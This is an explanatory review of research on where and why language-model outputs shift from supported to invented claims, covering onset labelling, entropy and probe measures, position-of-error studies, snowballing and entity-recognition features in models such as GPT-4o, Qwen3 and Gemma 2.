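# Transitions from grounded to confabulated content within long language-model outputs

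## What a transition is and what would count as seeing one

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. It can produce false statements as fluently as true ones, a failure researchers usually call hallucination. Long answers often contain both. A response may open with well-known facts and go on to names, dates and prizes that nobody can confirm, without any change of tone. A transition is the shift from grounded to invented content within a single answer. Researchers want to know whether anything inside the model marks this shift, and how close to the exact word they can locate it.

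Suppose a user asks for a short biography of a chemist (an invented one, for this example), and a model writes:

> Elna Torvald was a Swedish chemist, born in Uppsala in 1921. She studied at Uppsala University, won the Viklund Medal for her work on resins and died in Lund.

A checker with good records confirms all of this except two details. There is no Viklund Medal, and Torvald died in Gothenburg.

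Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word counts as one token, the biography has 29. The checker marks "Viklund Medal" (tokens 19 and 20) and "Lund" (token 29) as unsupported. A span is an unbroken run of unsupported tokens, and its onset is its first token. The biography therefore has two spans, with onsets at tokens 19 and 29. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) uses "onset" only for the start of the first span, which is token 19 here.

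Real labels work in much the same way. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) take the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia" from a ChatGPT biography, split it into two atomic facts, and find the date true and the place false. They then label the words accordingly, counting neutral words such as "he" and "on" as supported.

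Where a span begins is partly a convention. An annotator who marks whole claims might start the first one at "won", two tokens before "Viklund". Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that an error can also start late in a phrase, since only the final "02" may be wrong in "born in 2002". Annotation choices alone can therefore move an onset by a few tokens, before any detector is involved.

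### How a model writes the next token

Nearly all current models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the loop they run. The model turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises that vector. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward step transforms the result, and both add their output to what was already there:

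hidden state after layer *l* = hidden state after layer *l* − 1 + attention update + feed-forward update

These intermediate vectors are the hidden states. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary and rescales the scores into probabilities. It draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the loop again.

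No step in this loop compares the text with the world, and every token drawn becomes context for the next. Once "Viklund" is in the text, "Medal" is a likely continuation, even though "Viklund" had no basis. This is one reason to pay particular attention to onsets. Snel and Oh (2025) report in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* that the first token of a hallucinated span is far easier to detect than the tokens after it.

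### What researchers can measure

Token entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. If the candidates have probabilities *p*, the entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in bits. If the model gives Uppsala 0.97 and three other cities 0.01 each after "born in", the entropy is about 0.24 bits. If it gives four cities 0.25 each after "died in", the entropy is 2 bits. High entropy does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the relevant facts, though. After "She", the model could continue with "studied", "worked" or "grew up" and be right each time.

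Semantic entropy is meant to remove that noise. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to one question, group the answers that imply each other, and compute the entropy over the groups. Ten differently worded answers that all place Torvald's birth in Uppsala form one group and give 0 bits, whereas treating each wording as a separate answer would give 3.3 bits. Five answers that place it in Lund and five in Stockholm give 1 bit. The method works on answers to questions rather than on tokens, so for a long text Farquhar and colleagues first break the passage into claims and have a model write questions that each claim would answer.

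Other methods read the hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that turns a hidden state into a score. Obeso and colleagues use the simplest kind, *pᵢ* = σ(**w** · **h***ᵢ* + *b*), where **h***ᵢ* is the hidden state of token *i*, **w** and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A probe learns whatever predicts its labels, so if names and dates are wrong more often than prepositions, part of its accuracy can come from just recognising names and dates.

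A feature is a direction in the space of hidden states that is active when some concept or condition is present. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that needs no labels. The first layer converts a hidden state into a much longer list of feature activations, and a penalty during training keeps nearly all of them at zero. The second layer rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum of feature directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, so that a few active features approximately account for the hidden state at each token. People then interpret what a feature means from the texts that activate it.

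Probes and features show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether it does by intervening on the model. In activation patching, they copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes.

The usual measure of a detector is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random unsupported item above a random supported one. Suppose a detector gives the unsupported words "Viklund" and "Lund" 0.8 and 0.4, and gives the supported words "Uppsala", "1921" and "resins" 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. These form six pairs of one unsupported and one supported word. The detector ranks every pair correctly except "Lund" and "resins", so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC does not account for time, as Itkin objects. If an alarm for the medal sounds only at "for", token 21, the detection delay is two tokens and the reader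 has already seen the whole false name.

### Grounded in what?

A claim is unsupported only relative to some reference. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) separate factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which includes agreement with text the user supplied. Their example of a factuality failure is a model that credits Thomas Edison with the telephone. Their example of a faithfulness failure is a summary that places the source of the Nile in mountain ranges when the document gives the Great Lakes region. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) make the general point that every such label assumes a reference "world", which may be a document, a database or the facts at large, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources.

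Checking a claim against the facts can give the opposite verdict from checking it against a source document. If the user had pasted in an obituary of Torvald that left out the birthplace, "Uppsala" would be true but unsupported by the document. If the obituary had wrongly named Lund as the place of death, an output that repeated the error would be faithful to the document but false.

Whether the model has a source document also changes what a transition would be. When a model summarises a document, the facts are in the earlier tokens, and it can retrieve them through attention. When it answers without a document, the facts have to come from its weights, the numbers fixed in training. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) calls this ability parametric factuality. A model that stops following a document might look quite different inside from one that runs out of stored facts, and a detector trained on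 one case may not work on the other. Itkin uses RAGTruth, a corpus whose labels compare answers with supplied documents, as do Snel and Oh. Yeh and colleagues and Obeso and colleagues test answers written without a supplied document.

### Unsupported is not the same as confabulated

The label describes the text, whereas calling the text confabulated means claiming that the model produced it without having, or without using, stored knowledge of the fact. Either can apply without the other.

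A model can give a correct answer without recalling the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored the fact, or it may only have learned that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. The paper therefore separates exact recall from heuristics of this sort. Its other two categories are guesswork, where the model gives an answer of the right type that is not consistent across paraphrases, and ordinary text in which no fact is at stake. "Uppsala University" might also be a heuristic answer. A model that had stored only Torvald's birthplace could produce it, and the checker would still mark it as supported. In that case the model stopped drawing on knowledge of Torvald's education at token 15, four tokens before the first labelled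 onset.

A well-learned association can also be wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, contrast two false or baseless completions. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names occur together so often in its training text. It may also say that Brenda Johnston, about whom it has stored nothing, was born in Portland. A checker treats the two answers alike, although the first draws on something the model stored about Obama, only not his birthplace. Such cases are hard to fit into any definition of confabulation. They are also a serious problem for detection, because a signal that tracks whether the model is recalling something about a person would stay on during the Obama error. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, similarly distinguish errors where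 the model does not hold the right answer from errors it makes despite holding it.

The standard way to tell from the outside whether a model lacks knowledge or misuses it is to ask again. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates, which looks like guessing. But researchers disagree about what repeated asking reveals and what to call the errors it finds. Farquhar and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. Their example is a model that names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. Yarin Gal, one of those colleagues, is also an author of *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same word for errors that persist across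 every rephrasing and every sampling setting. By that definition, a wrong answer about sotorasib would be a semantic illusion, not a confabulation, because another run gives the right answer.

When a model recovers an answer, Kim and colleagues infer that the knowledge was accessible. That inference is weaker when there are few plausible answers. If a model picks at random among four cities, one of which is correct, it has about a 94% chance of picking the correct one at least once in ten independent tries. They acknowledge that the test can also miss knowledge that was accessible, because a paraphrase nobody tried might have worked. Behaviour alone cannot settle whether a model holds a fact, which is much of the reason for examining its internals.

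### Three pictures of a transition

Two probabilities are enough to distinguish the main shapes a transition could take. Let *p* be the chance that a supported token is followed by an unsupported one, and *q* the chance that an unsupported token is followed by another unsupported one. Itkin models labelled text as a two-state chain with these probabilities.

In the first picture, the model switches once, when it runs out of knowledge, and does not recover, so *q* is close to 1. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) hold a version of this view, in which models state correct facts first and then "drift away". To measure drift, they list the facts in a text and try every place to cut the list. For each cut, they average the share of supported facts before it and the share of unsupported facts after it. The cut with the highest average is the drift point, and that average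 is the drift score. Torvald's biography holds eight facts: nationality, profession, birthplace, birth year, university, medal, field of work and place of death. If each side must keep at least two facts, the best cut falls after the university. All five facts before it are supported and two of the three after it are not, which gives a score of 0.83. A perfect switch would score 1. Because the score comes from the best cut, a random ordering can also score well above 0.5, so the score should be compared with those of shuffled versions of the same facts. This picture predicts a signal inside the model that jumps once and stays high.

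In the second picture, the text repeatedly moves from supported content into short confabulated spans and back. Here *q* is clearly below 1 and *p* stays constant, so token 500 is no riskier than token 50. Itkin's fitted *q* of 0.907 implies that these spans average about 11 tokens. An internal signal should spike at "Viklund", fall back by "resins" and spike again at "Lund".

The risk *p* may instead rise gradually as the answer goes on. Unsupported spans would then become more frequent towards the end without any single boundary, and an internal score might begin to rise before the first unsupported span. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) come closest to this view in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, where they treat hallucination in long reasoning as an evolving state. They use one score for whether the current step introduces something unsupported and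 another for whether the reasoning so far depends on such material. The first can jump between neighbouring steps, while the second should change more smoothly and can fall again if the reasoning recovers.

Labels alone will often fail to distinguish these pictures. If everything after "University" were false, including the resins, the labels would still return to "supported" at "for her work on", because neutral words count as supported. One lasting switch would then look like several short spans. Counting facts instead of tokens avoids this. Averages can also mislead. If every answer has one sharp switch, but at a different place in each, the error rate averaged over many answers will climb smoothly, as though risk rose gradually in all of them. Distinguishing these two cases requires traces of single answers.

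The model may also never have stored where Torvald died, in which case its knowledge didn't change during the answer and the text only reached a fact the model lacked. Biographies tend to begin with the facts that are easiest to find, so a change in the labels could reflect only the order of topics. Seeing a transition would require an internal signal that shifts within single answers, at or before the onset, and by more than the arrival of a name or a date explains. The signal would also have to track whether the model recalled a fact rather than whether its statement is true, so it would have to react to a lucky guess of "Uppsala University" as well as to the incorrect "Lund". If the signal is part of the mechanism rather than a by-product, patching it from one run into another should change what the model writes next.

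## Where unsupported claims fall in long answers, and why

Researchers can look for a transition without examining the model's internals. They can collect long answers, split them into claims, check each claim and see whether the unsupported ones come late. Most groups that have done this find that they do, but the groups disagree about the cause, partly because they measure the rise in unsupported claims differently.

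### Longer biographies contain more errors

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. The model had no source document, so "grounded" here means based on stored knowledge. An automatic checker split each biography into individual claims and looked for support for each one on Wikipedia, then in Google results if Wikipedia had none. It found support for 94.5% of the claims at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In descriptions of 140 things other than people, such as the Hendra virus, the share fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

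These are averages over whole answers, so they understate the change within an answer. Suppose that a longer biography continues a shorter one and that facts arrive at a steady rate per word. Then 5.5% of the facts in the first hundred words are unsupported. For the 200-word average to reach 7.8%, the rate in the second hundred must be 2 × 7.8 − 5.5 = 10.1%, and the rate in the remaining 300 words is about 10.6%. By this rough estimate, nearly all of the rise comes within the first 200 words. This fits another test in the same paper, where the checker found support for 97.1% of the facts in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second and 90.8% across all sentences after the first.

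Spataru and colleagues, who look for the single cut that best separates correct facts from incorrect ones, also find that errors start early. In biographies by Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, the cut fell within the first tenth of the facts 37% of the time. Fewer than 7% of the biographies had ten correct facts before the first wrong one. The researchers also shuffled the facts to see how much separation chance would produce, and a little over 40% of the biographies were clearly more separated than that. In the others, chance could account for the separation, without a switch from correct to incorrect facts.

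GPT-4o's decline with length is only four points, small enough that checker errors could account for some of it. The checker agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of a sample of 786 facts. Errors that are equally common at every length would leave the trend intact, but the checker counts a fact as unsupported when it finds no confirmation, and obscure details are harder to confirm than famous ones. If longer biographies contain more obscure details, the checker may wrongly mark a larger share of their facts as unsupported.

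### Summaries and image descriptions

In a summary, grounded content is whatever the source document supports, so the model does not run out of facts as it might when writing from memory. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) still found a similar pattern. They had four models summarise Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and let the long summaries run to 30% of the article's length. They split each summary into atomic facts, used a second model to score how strongly each sentence of the article implied each fact, and kept each fact's highest score. For Llama 3.1 8B on the longest articles, the average scores for successive fifths of the summary were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61. The last fifth scored lowest, or tied for lowest, at every article length.

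Mistral 7B was an exception, as the last fifth of its summaries of 7,000-token articles was the best. Yang and colleagues found that Llama gave the last sentence of its own summary nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle one, while Mistral attended to the three about equally. They suggest that a model becomes less faithful to the source when it attends more to its own text. Two models are too few to establish this, but another result is consistent with it. When they had Llama summarise an article in chunks and then merge the pieces, the last fifth scored 2.0 points below the average of the others, instead of 10.3.

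They also asked whether summaries in general end with material less closely tied to the source. On news articles, scores for summaries written by people dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, while scores for Llama's kept falling. The scoring method could still exaggerate the fall, because it would give a low score to a closing sentence that faithfully draws together several parts of an article but doesn't follow from any one sentence of it.

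In image description, content is grounded when the object named is in the picture. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) reports on 1,500 captions by the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5. Invented objects made up 4.12% of the objects mentioned in the first claim and 17.92% of those in the fourth claim or later. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025), Zheng, Qian and colleagues cropped the image to about a third of its area or, in another test, put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes left the model less to describe, and invented objects appeared earlier in the response.

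Not every dataset shows a rise in unsupported claims towards the end of answers. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic increase in WH, a dataset of outputs that each contain several claims. However, WH had too few of the longest answers, where a rise should be easiest to see, for the paper's significance tests.

### Three explanations, tested on GPT-4o

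Unsupported claims could become more common as an answer gets longer for at least three reasons. Errors might propagate, each making the next more likely. The growing context might itself make accurate recall harder. Or the model might first use the facts it recalls most reliably, leaving only less reliable ones for later, which Zhao and colleagues call facts exhaustion. They tested all three explanations on biographies.

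For propagation, they wrote each biography as a row of numbers *x*, with 0 for a supported fact and 1 for an unsupported one, and computed the autocorrelation at lag *k*:

*rₖ* = Σ (*xₜ* − *x̄*)(*xₜ₊ₖ* − *x̄*) / Σ (*xₜ* − *x̄*)²

Here *x̄* is the share of unsupported facts in that biography. The result is near zero if an error at one place does not help predict whether the fact *k* places later is unsupported. The formula subtracts each biography's average, so a high overall error rate does not by itself produce a correlation. The value was about 0.1 between neighbouring facts and close to zero at greater distances. For neighbouring facts, GPT-3.5 gave about the same value and Llama 3.1 8B gave 0.18.

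A correlation between errors in neighbouring sentences doesn't show whether the first caused the second, so the researchers also planted errors. They made the opening sentence of each biography false and had GPT-4o continue from there. In their example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. These edits cut the accuracy of the opening sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%. Accuracy in the second sentence fell by only half a percentage point, and the text after the opening was slightly more accurate than in the unaltered biographies (91.2% against 90.8%).

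This is good evidence because the person and the topic stay the same and only the error changes. But it covers only a narrow kind of error. A wrong birth date has little effect on what the rest of the text must say, and the altered sentence was still mostly true. If the opening had called Ford a professional footballer, a consistent continuation would have had to include invented clubs and seasons. A planted error also differs from one the model makes itself, because the model's own error may be a sign that it knows little about the subject.

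To test the effect of context length, they had GPT-4o write 100 to 500 words on a person's early life or personal life, then 200 words on the person's career. They checked only the career section. With early life first, its accuracy fell from 92.50% after the shortest section to 92.26% after about 400 words. With personal life first, it rose slightly, from 92.49% to 92.79%. The result is also evidence against error propagation, since a longer first section would normally contain more errors. It is weak evidence about contexts of many thousands of tokens.

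The remaining explanation is exhaustion. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote 400 words on one topic, such as early life, and another 400 words on a second topic, such as career. In the other condition, it wrote two answers that each covered both topics in 200 words apiece, with the topics in opposite orders. Each topic received 400 words in total in both conditions, but in the second the model never wrote more than 200 words on a topic at a time. Accuracy was higher in the second condition for every pair of topics, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For early life and career, it rose from 86.02% to 88.27%.

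The experiment shows that going deeper into one topic reduces accuracy when total length stays the same, but not that the model has no stored knowledge of the details it gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine GPT-4o's knowledge directly, and one of their own examples fits poorly with the exhaustion account. In a 200-word answer on the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, which they mark as an error. Its 100-word answer dated his term from February 2010. Since the shorter answer already covered this fact, the error looks more like unreliable recall than a sign that the model had run out of better-known facts.

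*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 open models on five questions about each of 600 Wikipedia topics, asked once separately and once combined in a single request. The request fixed which facts the models had to give, so they could not begin with whatever they knew best. Accuracy in the combined answers still fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth.

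Some of that fall may reflect the questions themselves. Another model wrote them from the Wikipedia article, and articles tend to put prominent facts near the top, so later questions may be harder. Accuracy by position on the same questions asked alone would show whether they are, but the main analysis gives positions only for the combined answers. The questions that a model got right in only one format are more informative. The model usually answered them correctly when they were asked separately and incorrectly in the long answer. Barring lucky guesses, it had stored those facts but failed to use them, which facts exhaustion does not explain.

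### Snowballing

The idea that one false statement leads a model into others is usually called snowballing, after *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* by Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4, the leading models of the time, 1,500 yes/no questions. A third were about whether a number was prime, a third about whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given university, and a third about whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always opened with "Yes" or "No" and justified it afterwards. ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%.

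The models often justified their answers with false claims that they could identify as false when asked separately. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factors, but when asked separately, it answered that 13 is not a factor. Across the three sets, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false claims as false when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT identified 67%. Part of this result could be due to a tendency to answer "No", since all the numbers in the prime set were prime and "No" was always the correct answer to a question about a proposed factor.

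The senator questions come closest to testing recall of stored facts. GPT-4 wrongly answered "Yes" to 435 of the 500 and named someone who supposedly fit the description, but it later rejected its own claim in 323 of those cases. In one answer, it said that John P. Hale of New Hampshire attended the University of Pennsylvania. When asked about Hale alone, it correctly named Bowdoin College. A checker would mark the Pennsylvania claim as unsupported, but GPT-4 confabulated it by failing to use knowledge it had.

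The design makes such errors very likely, because a model that has answered "Yes" can stay consistent only by naming a senator. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, error rates fell to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. Biographies seldom commit a model so firmly, and that probably explains much of the contrast with the altered birth dates, which GPT-4o could leave in place while getting everything else right. Zhang and colleagues also expected snowballing in open-ended text but did not test for it there.

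### Larger models and steeper relative rises

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined where unsupported claims fall in open-ended text from models of different sizes. The fullest series covers six versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Without a source document, the models answered prompts from LongFact++, a collection of open-domain requests for long factual answers. Claude, with web search, extracted and labelled the claims. Chakrabarti then fitted a logistic curve to the labels to estimate the chance that a claim is unsupported at each relative position from 0 (the start of the answer) to 1 (the end). Each answer has its own baseline in the fit, so a few answers on hard topics do not determine the slope.

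The paper gives the result as a starting rate and a relative rise. Qwen3-32B starts with 11.1% of claims unsupported, and the rate rises by 152.8% of that figure:

11.1% × (1 + 1.528) = 28.1%

Qwen3-0.6B's rate of unsupported claims starts at 63.0% and rises by a relative 13.9%, to 71.8%. The same arithmetic gives the end rate and absolute rise for each size. The last column shows the odds (unsupported claims per supported claim) at the end divided by the odds at the start.

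| Model | Start | End | Rise in points | Relative rise | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 | 13.9% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 56.9% | 18.6 | 48.5% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 | 86.6% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20.5 | 96.6% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 | 82.1% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 | 152.8% | 3.1 |

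The relative rise grows with model size, apart from a dip at 14B, but the absolute rise peaks at 4B and is smaller for the largest model than for the 1.7B one. The larger model is also more accurate at every point in the answer. Qwen3-32B ends at about the rate where the 4B model starts, and well below the 1.7B model's starting rate.

Relative rises favour small models because a rate of unsupported claims near 100% has little room to grow. The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold increase in degradation with scale, is an extreme case from its biography prompts. Qwen3-1.7B starts with 90.1% of claims unsupported, so even if every claim at the end were unsupported, the relative rise would be only 11%. The measured rise is 5.8%. Qwen3-32B starts at 13.8% and rises by 229.6%, to about 45%. Odds have no such ceiling, and on that scale the 32B model does deteriorate more than the smallest one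 on LongFact++, although the sizes between them follow no steady order. This gives some support to the claim that larger models hold up less well relative to where they begin. But the title's "reliability scales inversely" is too strong if reliability means the chance that a given claim is true.

Relative rises are also sensitive to small errors in the starting rate. If the true rate for Qwen3-32B were 14.1% at the start and 28.1% at the end, the relative rise would be 99% instead of 153%. Chakrabarti says that the verifier's mistakes affect early claims most, and did not have people spot-check its labels.

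Chakrabarti checked whether ignorance of the subject explains the pattern. A third set of prompts covered subjects taken from real conversations with chatbots, and Chakrabarti separated those that have a Wikipedia page from those that do not. The rise within answers was statistically clear for 10 of 11 models on subjects with a page and for 6 of 11 on the rest. Chakrabarti concludes that available knowledge changes the starting rate but does not remove the rise. But exhaustion should produce much the same result, since a model has to know some facts about a subject before it can run out of them.

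### Does one unsupported claim lead to another?

For the Qwen3 models up to 8B, Chakrabarti also counted how often supported and unsupported claims were followed by an unsupported one. The main comparison uses only mixed answers, those with at least one supported and one unsupported claim, to limit the influence of topics on which a model knows everything or nothing. The relative risk is the rate of unsupported claims after an unsupported claim divided by the rate after a supported one.

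| Model | After a supported claim | After an unsupported claim | Difference | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 |

An unsupported claim is more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, and the ratio between the two risks increases from 1.08 to 1.71 as models get bigger. Chakrabarti takes this to mean that bigger models snowball faster. But from 1.7B parameters upwards, an unsupported claim adds almost the same number of percentage points to the risk of another, whatever the model's size. The ratio increases because the risk after a supported claim falls.

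At first sight this contradicts Zhao and colleagues, who found error propagation weak and short-lived. Itkin's two-state chain puts the two measures on one scale, with claims in place of tokens. As before, an unsupported item follows a supported one with chance *p* and an unsupported one with chance *q*. Let *u* be the long-run share of unsupported claims. For such a chain the autocorrelation between neighbours is simply the difference in risk, and the long-run share follows from it:

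*r₁* = *q* − *p*

*u* = *p* / (1 − *r₁*)

The 8B model's difference of 21 points is thus an autocorrelation of about 0.21, close to the 0.18 that Zhao and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The conversion also works in reverse. If 9% of GPT-4o's facts are unsupported and *r₁* is 0.1, then *p* is 0.09 × 0.9, or about 8%, and *q* is about 18%. The relative risk is then 2.2, higher than any in Chakrabarti's table for mixed answers, even though a correlation of 0.1 sounds negligible.

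The chain can also be used to estimate how much propagation matters. If an unsupported claim had no effect on the next one, *q* would equal *p*, and the long-run share would fall from *u* to *p*, which by the second equation is a reduction by a fraction *r₁*. On these assumptions, propagation accounts for about a tenth of GPT-4o's unsupported facts and about a fifth of those in Qwen3-8B's mixed answers.

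It also cannot produce a long climb. If the 8B chain starts from a supported claim, the chance of an unsupported one is 29% for the next claim, 35% for the one after that, then 36%, and it levels off at 37%. But in Chakrabarti's plots for biographies, the rate rises roughly in a straight line from start to end. Something else must be raising the risk of a fresh error as the answer goes on, and exhaustion is the obvious candidate. An early error could also have effects many claims later, but Zhao and colleagues found almost no correlation at longer distances in their biographies.

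Even these shares are probably too high, because differences in topic difficulty can look like propagation. Suppose half of a model's answers are on easy topics, where 20% of claims are unsupported, and half are on hard topics, where 60% are. Suppose also that no claim within an answer influences the next. Across all the answers, a claim is unsupported 50% of the time after an unsupported claim, because most unsupported claims come from the hard topics, and 33% of the time after a supported one. The relative risk is 1.5 even though nothing has propagated. If the answers are long, keeping only those that mix supported and unsupported claims would not remove the effect, because nearly all of them will be mixed.

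Chakrabarti's control removes much of the confounding from topic difficulty. The 8B model's relative risk was 2.85 over all answers and 1.71 in mixed ones. The restriction may also discard some genuine snowballs, in which every claim was false from the first onwards. The same confounding affects the streaks that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues describe. Accuracy was 57% after four correct answers, against a baseline of 30%, and 24% after three wrong answers, against a baseline of 45%. Half of their topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, so a run of correct answers is partly a sign of a popular topic. The autocorrelation in GPT-4o's biographies is less affected because it compares each fact with the average of its own biography, but neighbouring facts can still share a difficult subtopic, such as a person's schooling.

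The studies also differ in ways that could affect their results. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o always take the most probable token, whereas Chakrabarti's models sampled tokens according to their probabilities. This is unlikely to explain why the results differ, because the relative risk stayed between 1.4 and 2.2 when Chakrabarti reran 32 prompts without random sampling. The studies differ more in how much text counts as one claim. GPT-4o's biographies had about 60 atomic facts after the opening sentence, many of them fragments of one statement, while the Qwen3 biographies averaged eight or fewer. The next claim can therefore be the next few words in Zhao's study but the next sentence in Chakrabarti's.

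The studies report largely compatible measurements but disagree about the cause. The only direct test of whether errors propagate in ordinary biographies altered the opening sentences and found almost no propagation, though it covered only one model and one mild kind of error. Chakrabarti's causal argument rests on an intervention that changes the model's next-token probabilities, which is a different test from counting claims.

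### What position cannot show

A curve of error rate against position combines errors on facts the model never stored with errors on facts it stored but failed to use. The curve could also rise without a switch inside the model, which might attempt every recall in the same way and succeed less often as the facts become more obscure. Chakrabarti argues instead that the errors reflect how a model chooses among candidates it already ranks correctly. The rise with position doesn't settle this claim about the model's internals, because it fits equally well with lesser-known facts coming later.

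Position also sets a baseline that any internal signal should beat. In Qwen3-32B's answers on LongFact++, the unsupported rate rises from 11.1% to 28.1%. If that rise is linear, a detector that scored each claim only by its position in the answer would have an AUC of about 0.59. A hidden-state signal that did no better might only be tracking how much the model had already written.

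## Features that mark known and unknown entities

Some features inside language models respond differently to names the model has facts about than to names it does not. These features might help show whether a model that made an error lacked the fact or failed to recall it, which error counts cannot show. Nearly all the evidence for them comes from short prompts about one person, film, city or song, and a long biography is a harder case.

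### Finding the features

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They prompted the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two open models from Google, to complete statements such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" without a source document. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

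The label "known" is therefore imprecise. Wikidata can supply six kinds of attribute for a film (director, screenwriter, release date, genre, running time and cast), so a film could count as known even if the model got four of them wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that a model can correctly guess an attribute of an entity it has no information about.

They then recorded the hidden state at the last token of each name and used sparse autoencoders to convert it into feature activations. Each feature received a separation score. For unknown entities, the score is

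*s* = (share of unknown entities that activate the feature) − (share of known entities that activate it)

and for known entities the sign is reversed. A feature that is active on 60% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.55. To find features that work across topics, Ferrando and colleagues computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, kept the lowest of the four, and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. A feature that scored 0.55 on players but 0.1 on songs would thus count as 0.1. They also excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers, and in Gemma 2 2B separation stopped improving at around layer 9 of 26.

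The top "unknown" feature activates on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while the top "known" feature activates on the real names they are based on. The researchers checked that the features do more than detect improbable tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation between a token's probability and either feature's activation was below 0.07.

The features were also tested on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown feature was active on 53% of the titles and the known feature on 6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the equivalent figures were 76% and 13%. Gemma's unknown feature was inactive for nearly half of the songs, which the model was very unlikely to have seen, so its inactivity is weak evidence that the model knows something. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, found a similar imbalance when they retested Gemma's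 two features on 800 held-out entities, with an AUC of 0.874 for the known feature and 0.745 for the unknown feature.

### Steering towards refusal or invention

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues turned to the chat version of Gemma 2, which Google had trained to decline some questions it cannot answer. They added a multiple of the feature's direction **d** to the hidden state **h**:

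**h** → **h** + α**d**

The vector was added to the hidden state at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. With α between 400 and 550, the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state.

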